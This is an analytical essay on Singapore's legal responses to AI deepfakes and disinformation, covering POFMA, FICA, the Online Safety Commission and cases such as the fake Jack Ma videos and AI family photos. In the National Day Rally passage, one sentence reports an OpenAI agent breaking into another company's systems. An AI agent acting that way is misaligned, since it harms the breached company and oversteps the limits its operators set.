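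Two weeks later, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) reported videos that used the likeness of Alibaba's founder to mix praise of Singapore with falsehoods. They had more than a million views. ELIONA would not cover these deepfakes even during an election, because Ma is not a candidate in Singapore. NUS Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* quotes Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, on why people keep watching videos they half suspect are synthetic: "detection does not equal rejection". If he is right, the government cannot rely on viewers noticing that a video is fake.

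The invented stories have continued. In November, CNA's *Why Singapore is a prime target for disinformation campaigns* (2026) described a false report of a secret meeting with Singapore's ambassador to Indonesia.

### The 14 posts about Indians in Singapore

On 6 June 2026 the police ordered Google, Meta and X to block 14 posts, mostly in Chinese, for users in Singapore. The posts suggested that Indians were overrunning the country, that its multiracial policy was a façade to please the West, and that ethnic Indian politicians would favour Indian immigrants. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Disabling Directions under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) also describes demeaning language, such as "concentration of curry".

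The government has not shown that AI made these posts, though people have discussed them alongside AI-made disinformation. The ministry said the posts selectively used images and footage of crowds in Little India, probably on migrant workers' day off, and of Indian worshippers at a festival in Pagoda Street. When a reporter suggested to Edwin Tong, the law minister, that Singapore had faced similar AI-generated videos before, he neither confirmed nor denied that AI was involved (the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Doorstop by Mr Edwin Tong* (2026)). In July Goh Pei Ming told Parliament that AI-enabled content had increased in recent years, but he was describing a general trend (the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigation findings on social media posts targeting Singapore's Indian community* (2026)). An AI voice may have read some of the scripts, but this would not have changed the legal case.

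That case rested on section 298A of the Penal Code, which covers promoting ill will between racial groups. The police blocked the posts under the Online Criminal Harms Act, which applies to content that amounts to a listed offence, whether or not it is false. POFMA would have been a poor fit, since calling multiracialism a façade is more an opinion than a statement of fact. *PM Wong on population, AI-enabled disinformation* (Ng, 2026) reports that Wong nevertheless named POFMA as a safeguard when asked about the posts two days later.

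Investigators traced the content to a platform probably based in China. Tong said there was no evidence of a campaign by any government and that various foreign internet users had probably produced it "organically". The ministry's statement that day, however, reported "deliberate efforts" to spread more such content in Singapore. Both could be true if local or foreign accounts spread material that others had made.

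A reporter also asked Tong whether the government was drawing attention to posts that few people had seen, much as Focus Malaysia had argued about PAS. Tong gave no viewing figures but replied that it was "not just about traction", because the posts divided people and came from abroad.

K. Shanmugam told Parliament in August that the platforms had complied and that the Act also covers AI-generated content. When an MP asked whether the originating platform had received an order, he mentioned only "a number of platforms" that many Singaporeans use (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Enforcement of online harms legislation's orders on non-English overseas platforms*, 2026). Blocking copies on those platforms protects most local users but does little to stop new copies from appearing.

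### Who decides under each law

The authorities have several laws to choose from, and the choice determines who makes the decision.

| Law | What the authorities must find | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Elections Act | Unlawful online election advertising, such as a foreigner's | The Returning Officer or an assistant |
| POFMA | A false statement of fact, and a public interest in acting | Any minister, or a senior civil servant during an election |
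| Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021 | Suspected online activity for a foreign principal, and a public interest in acting | The home affairs minister |
| Online Criminal Harms Act | Content linked to a listed criminal offence | The police and other designated officers |

Under POFMA, a minister can instruct an office within the media regulator to issue a direction against a falsehood in the public interest, which includes protecting elections, preventing tension between groups and maintaining confidence in the government. A correction direction makes the publisher post a notice that the statement is false, which may link to the facts, but leaves the original in place. A targeted correction direction makes a platform show the notice to everyone who saw the falsehood there. Stronger directions can remove content or restrict fake accounts. During the election period, ministers must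 leave these decisions to senior civil servants they have appointed in advance. This keeps candidates from ruling on their opponents' statements, although those officials normally work for the same ministers.

The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, or FICA, targets covert campaigns. It lets the home affairs minister order platforms to block content or accounts on suspicion that someone is acting for a foreign principal, such as a government or foreign organisation. The minister need not show that the content is false. Appeals go to a tribunal chaired by a Supreme Court judge, and the ordinary courts can review only whether the minister followed the procedure. In July 2024 the ministry used FICA against 95 accounts linked to the network of Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman. Some of the accounts had carried claims that a foreign actor was behind Wong's selection as prime minister.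 The government has said that FICA does not target foreigners who comment openly under their own names, which may explain why it used election law against the PAS politicians.

Neo Kok Beng, a nominated MP, asked in July 2026 whether POFMA and FICA were too reactive. Goh answered that the government had various tools and could also go "upstream", according to *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space* (Hamzah, 2026).

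### The case against POFMA

Under POFMA, ministers judge claims about their own government. The first correction direction, in 2019, went to Brad Bowyer of the Progress Singapore Party over a post that suggested, among other things, that the government controlled the commercial decisions of the state investment firms Temasek and GIC. His party objected that a minister could declare something false without meeting any criteria or standards. Workers' Party MPs had all voted against the law that year. The Wong videos would have raised the same difficulty in an extreme form, since the prime minister himself or members of his Cabinet would have ruled on stories about his survival.

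The government answers that it gives reasons, that a correction lets readers compare both versions, and that anyone who disagrees can go to court. An appeal to the High Court can cost as little as S$200, and the rules are meant to get it heard within about nine days. The judges can decide for themselves whether a statement is factual and whether it is false, but they ask only whether the minister's reading of the post is reasonable, which favours the minister when a post is ambiguous. The correction notice also normally goes up before the appeal, and the whole 2025 campaign lasted nine days.

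Figures on POFMA's use support the government on removals. By 1 July 2026, ministers had used the law in 92 cases, issuing 146 correction directions, 39 targeted correction directions and five general ones, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). They had never issued a direction to stop communicating a falsehood or to disable access to it. The authorities have, however, blocked access through five access blocking orders and three access disabling orders, which they can use when a publisher or website owner does not comply. The original statement therefore usually stays visible if the publisher carries the government's notice beside it.

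The Online Citizen also argues that ministers have used POFMA overwhelmingly against politicians, independent media and activists, though they presented it in 2019 as a defence against bots, fake accounts and foreign operations. The outlet has itself received POFMA directions and gives no breakdown of the cases. But the official count supports part of its argument, because it also shows zero account restriction directions, the tool designed for bots and fake accounts. In July 2024, the home affairs ministry used FICA instead to act against the Guo accounts. For the Wong videos, the government could have ordered a targeted correction in Mandarin, shown to everyone who had watched them on YouTube, without finding the makers or removing anything.

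## Online harms and Wong's argument about public trust

Election law and POFMA offer little to a private person depicted in a deepfake. On 1 October 2024, the month Parliament passed ELIONA, Wong launched Smart Nation 2.0, the government's revised plan for using technology, and promised an agency for such people. The plan's goals are growth, community and trust. In *PM Lawrence Wong at the Launch of Smart Nation 2.0*, Wong (2024) uses "trust" to mean people's confidence that systems are reliable, that they will be safe online, and that they can get "effective help and recourse if they encounter harms".

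Wong named scams, sexual harassment and cyberbullying as online harms. Victims could already ask a court for a protection order or go to the police, but he said proceedings take time. He added that few people know how to complain to a platform, and that the companies are slow and sometimes do nothing. He cited Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who can order the removal of some harmful content, and said Singapore would set up a dedicated agency.

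The published text does not contain the word "deepfake", although press reports used it. Wong discussed AI mainly as an economic opportunity and mentioned misinformation once, as a risk of using social media too much.

Evidence supported Wong's criticism of platforms. In February 2025 the media regulator found that companies had not promptly dealt with more than half of users' legitimate complaints about harmful posts, according to Reuters' *New Singapore law empowers commission to block harmful online content* (2025). *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims* (Lee and Koh, 2026) reports that platforms had been taking four days or more to respond.

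### What the 2025 Act does about fakes

Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act in November 2025, and the Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026. The Act lists 13 online harms, but the commission started with five: harassment, doxxing (publishing someone's identity details to harm them), stalking, intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The other eight will follow in stages. The 13 do not include fraud, so scams, the first harm Wong mentioned in his speech, remain mainly a matter for the police.

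The Act treats fakes differently depending on what they show. The table is based on the descriptions in the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission Launch Annex*, and the last column gives the position in October 2026.

| What someone has posted | Category in the Act | Can the victim report it to the commission? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-made intimate image of an adult | Intimate image abuse | Yes, directly |
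| An AI-made sexual, violent or abusive image of a child under 16 | Image-based child abuse | Yes, directly |
| A fake that is threatening, abusive, insulting, sexual or indecent | Online harassment | Yes, if the platform has not dealt with it within 24 hours |
| Another harmful fake of a real person | Inauthentic material abuse | Not yet |
| An account that poses as the victim | Online impersonation | Not yet |

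Starting with sexual images makes sense because the damage is severe even when nobody believes the picture is real. Lee (2026), in *Deepfake nudes inflict real harm despite being fake*, describes content creator Mathilda Huang, who found deepfake nudes of herself online in August 2023. The person who posted them claimed they came from her account on a subscription site. Singapore has separately made deepfake sexual material a crime.

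The commission can act once it has reason to suspect an online harm, a much lower standard than proof in court. It can order the person who posted the material, the administrator of a group or the platform to cut off access to it in Singapore, and it can have accounts restricted. If a platform refuses, the commission can tell internet providers to block its website or app stores to stop offering its app. Disobeying a direction is a criminal offence.

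Six services have heavier duties: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X, TikTok and the local HardwareZone forums. The commission can order them to remove identical copies of a fake and to stop a banned user from opening new accounts. Telegram and WhatsApp are not on that list. The commission can still order Telegram to remove a particular image, but a victim whose picture is spreading between Telegram groups may have to report it repeatedly.

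Victims can also sue. A victim first sends the platform an online harm notice, and 12 services, this time including Telegram and WhatsApp, must then act by a deadline or persuade a court that doing so was not reasonable. They have six hours for the most explicit images, 24 hours for other intimate images and child abuse images, and 48 hours for everything else. If a claim over intimate images or child abuse images succeeds, the court must award at least S$5,000 for each image, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026).

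A victim needs the name of the person responsible in order to sue, and the commission can help to find it. Tong (2025), in *Closing Speech by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs*, conceded that some anonymous abusers will abandon their accounts when a platform asks who they are. He thought the alternative, making platforms identify every user in advance, would put too heavy a burden on the great majority who harm nobody.

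Elysa Chen, an MP, worried that platforms would remove too much. Tong replied that a little more caution was "not a bad thing" and that the Act leaves people free to express opinions, including on government policy. His answer does not quite address the incentive, since a platform risks damages if it ignores a notice but usually loses nothing by deleting a lawful post. Users can ask the commission to reconsider its directions, but that procedure does not cover posts a platform removes on its own to be safe.

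### What the commission has done so far

The commission handled more than 500 reports, mostly about doxxing and harassment, in its first two months (Zachariah, 2026, *500+ reports in 2 months*). In one case, a pornographic website obeyed an order to remove a recording uploaded without the victim's consent. In another, Singapore Law Watch reports, a platform took down the phone numbers and photos of two children and suspended the accounts that had posted them.

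Sardar (2026), in *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*, writes that more than 90% of the reports referred to platforms had been resolved. That is encouraging compared with the regulator's 2025 finding, though "resolved" may not mean removed, and the figure leaves out reports that the commission did not refer. The published totals also don't separate AI-made material from other content. The commissioner, Francis Ng, has spoken of a disturbing case of AI sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, but one case doesn't show how common they are.

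Victims still find the process hard. AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) describes Renae Cheng, who has spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos in which a stranger kisses and gropes her. The man who made them also sent her rape and death threats. He lives overseas, where Singapore can do little to him directly, so an order to TikTok would help her more than an order to him. *Govt will work with designated platforms to respond faster to online harms* (Chee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Tong said the government wanted to make it easier for victims to send notices to platforms.

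### The man in the AI family photos

A case that became public eight days before the commission opened shows where the gaps are. Around December 2025, a man the press calls Luke, who was single, learned of online photos that showed him with a fiancée and their baby. The woman was a former schoolmate he had barely spoken to and had last seen about 15 years earlier. She had posted pictures of the two of them on dates, of herself pregnant, and of Luke holding a newborn, captioned "My boys". In the original of the newborn photo, he was posing with a cake. She had also used real photos of his sister's small children, according to Stomp's *S'pore man targeted by former schoolmate who posted AI images of them* (2026).

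Luke had trouble sleeping and working. His sister asked the woman to remove the pictures and got no answer, so on 7 June 2026 she described the case on Threads, in a post that drew more than 12,000 likes. The woman then replied that she had done it out of love. Several people said they believed the woman had posed as Luke online to befriend them, in some cases as far back as 2017, well before AI could have made the family photos.

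If Luke went to the commission today, he would have trouble choosing a category. The pictures are not intimate in the Act's sense, and they are not obviously threatening, abusive or insulting, since they show a happy family. Stalking means repeated unwanted contact, and she seems to have avoided contacting him. Doxxing requires an intention to harm, which she denies having. The commission might read harassment broadly enough to help. Inauthentic material abuse and online impersonation fit the facts far better, but neither is in force.

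Luke does have another remedy under the Protection from Harassment Act, an older law that lets victims seek court orders. He went to the police and was reportedly advised to take action under the Act, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singaporean man traumatised over ex-schoolmate's AI photos of them as family* (2026). Kevin Liew, a lawyer, said victims of AI-generated images may seek protection under it (GJC Law's *AI Image Abuse*). But Luke would have to go through the courts, which Wong called slow in 2024.

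By 15 June the woman's Instagram account was no longer active. The timing suggests that a Threads post with 12,000 likes helped Luke more than any official procedure did, and few victims can expect that much attention.

### Three meanings of trust

In the 2024 speech, trust means users' confidence in online services and in the help available when those services fail. Response times and removal rates are reasonable measures of this trust, and the commission could plausibly improve it.

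When Wong took questions from about 250 media people at the Singapore Press Club on 8 June 2026, he was concerned instead with whether citizens can agree on basic facts. A faster takedown service for victims of harassment would do very little to help them agree.

The third meaning appeared on 23 August. In *National Day Rally 2026*, his main annual speech, Wong (2026) said that Singapore's strengths as a trading hub depend on the trust that other countries, businesses and investors place in its laws, its institutions and its word. Deepfakes can damage this kind of trust too. The Zoom scammers exploited that reputation when they forged a government guarantee. But Wong did not connect deepfakes to this kind of trust. He listed disinformation campaigns among the "grey-zone tactics" that states use short of war, and his example of the dangers of AI was an OpenAI agent that had broken into another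 company's systems.

At the rally, Wong also announced new rules for social media. Most platforms set a minimum age of 13 but let users declare their own age, so he said the government would require reliable checks. Platforms must also build in stronger protection for teenagers against features that keep them scrolling, and he may raise the minimum age for any that fail to. He justified the rules by pointing to compulsive use, saying that one in six people aged 10 to 24 showed signs of a problem. The rules reflect the 2024 idea of trust, and he did not present them as a defence against fakes.

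### Can a society hold together without shared facts?

The Press Club remarks contain Wong's broadest argument about disinformation. He was answering a question about the 14 blocked posts on Indians in Singapore. Put in order, the argument in Ng's report runs as follows:

1. AI and other technologies enable people to make more false content.
2. This makes it harder for people to agree on a basic set of facts.
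3. Without such agreement it becomes "impossible to hold a society together".
4. The state must therefore act when content crosses the line, and the media must help by building a system of news that people trust.

The growth in false content is the easiest part of Wong's argument to accept. CNA has counted hundreds of invented news videos, which cost almost nothing to make. But more false content does not necessarily mean that people see more of it. Most voters in Soon, Pang and Quek's survey recalled few or no AI fakes from the 2025 election, although the invented news videos appeared after it.

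It is less clear that fakes change what people believe. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed Americans an invented political scandal as video, audio or text, and found the deepfake video no more convincing than the other two. They used older tools, so a fake made today might be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that AI adds to the problem mainly by making lies easier to produce, since people were already willing to believe written ones.

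Exposing a deepfake doesn't fully undo its influence. In experiments described in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession despite an explicit warning that the video was fake. This supports Wong's worry and weakens the case for policies that depend on labels.

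Warnings about deepfakes and misinformation can also make people doubt what is true. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* that general warnings did not help people spot manipulated political videos but did make them more likely to dismiss real ones. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. These made people less likely to believe both false and true claims. If most of what people read is true, a small drop in belief in true news could do more harm than a larger drop in belief in false news does good. Greater scepticism would also help dishonest politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

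That matters for Wong, because warning the public is a large part of what he does. His scam warnings probably do little harm of this kind, since they tell people to ignore an offer or check it by another route. A general message that nobody can trust what they see any more is riskier. According to a headline from the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao listed by the Singapore Press Club (2026), he also told the Press Club that disinformation is like an endemic disease and that media literacy is key to dealing with it. Whether that helps depends on what the lessons teach, since people need practice in recognising reliable sources at least as much as in doubting.

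Surveys in Singapore show no collapse of trust so far. In the Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report*, the share of Singaporeans who trust most news most of the time stayed between roughly 40% and 50% from 2017 to 2025. About three-quarters trusted the government in the 2025 *Edelman Trust Barometer*. These surveys measure trust in institutions, and two people who both trust the government can still disagree about the facts of immigration. But if AI fakes were already destroying shared belief on a large scale, the figures would probably show some sign of it.

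Wong's claim that a society without shared facts cannot hold together is too strong. People in stable countries disagree about plenty of facts, including some important ones. It is much more convincing to say that a society needs broad agreement on a few facts, such as who won an election or whether one group has attacked another, because people act on those beliefs at once and may act violently. Distrust can also be a cause of false beliefs as well as a result, since people who already distrust the authorities or each other more readily accept a false story that fits.

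Singapore's own recent cases raise a further difficulty. Wong held a press conference about genuine Facebook posts, and the 14 posts behind the Press Club question used actual footage, while the plainly false videos about his own downfall led to no POFMA direction. The content his government treated as most divisive therefore shared an appeal to race or religion, and was not the content with the most false claims. People can quarrel about race and religion even when they agree on every fact.

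### Where the line is

An obvious objection to the Press Club argument is that Wong did not say what "the line" is. If the danger is that people stop agreeing on facts, almost any widely shared error or sincere but divisive opinion could cross it. A critic of the government would want to know beforehand which of these the state intends to stop.

The phrase comes from the newspaper's paraphrase of a live answer, and a prime minister taking questions can't be expected to quote statutes. The best reply is that Parliament has already drawn several lines, in different places for good reason. POFMA is limited to false statements of fact, whereas the law on racial ill will is not. The 2025 Act defines each harm separately, with illustrations, and Teo (2025), in *Second reading Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, said its thresholds are not met just because someone feels offended, "no matter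 who that someone is". A single definition for all of these would be either too narrow to cover doctored nude images or so broad that it covered rude opinions.

Criminal law can also apply to fakes that don't depict a person. In August 2026, a supposed crocodile sighting at Pandan Reservoir set off a search. The police later charged a 30-year-old man over the AI-generated photo with communicating a false message and obstructing the course of justice (CNA's *Man to be charged over AI-generated photo of crocodile at Pandan Reservoir* (2026)). A court jailed him in December. He said he had made the image for his own amusement and had not known how much trouble it would cause, according to CNA's *Man jailed after using AI to generate image of crocodile* (2026). Few people would call this a political use of the law, and the harm was easy to identify.

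This reply works well for specific harms, such as a wasted search or a sexual image, but less well for POFMA's "public interest" test, which relies on a minister's judgement. The decision not to act on the Wong videos showed that an outsider can't easily predict which false statements a minister will act on.

The same question came up over the commission. He Ting Ru proposed amendments to the Bill, including an exemption for material in the public interest. Teo rejected the exemption, saying that abusers could hide behind it and that the commissioner may take public interest into account anyway. Pritam Singh asked about the minister's power to give the commissioner directions. Teo answered that there was "no intent" to interfere in specific cases and that a direction might, for example, concern priorities for resources. Her assurance about how this government will behave is weaker than a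 rule that binds the next one. She also promised that the commission would publish guidelines on how it decides. If those include anonymised examples of both refused and granted requests, people will be able to see how the commission applies them.
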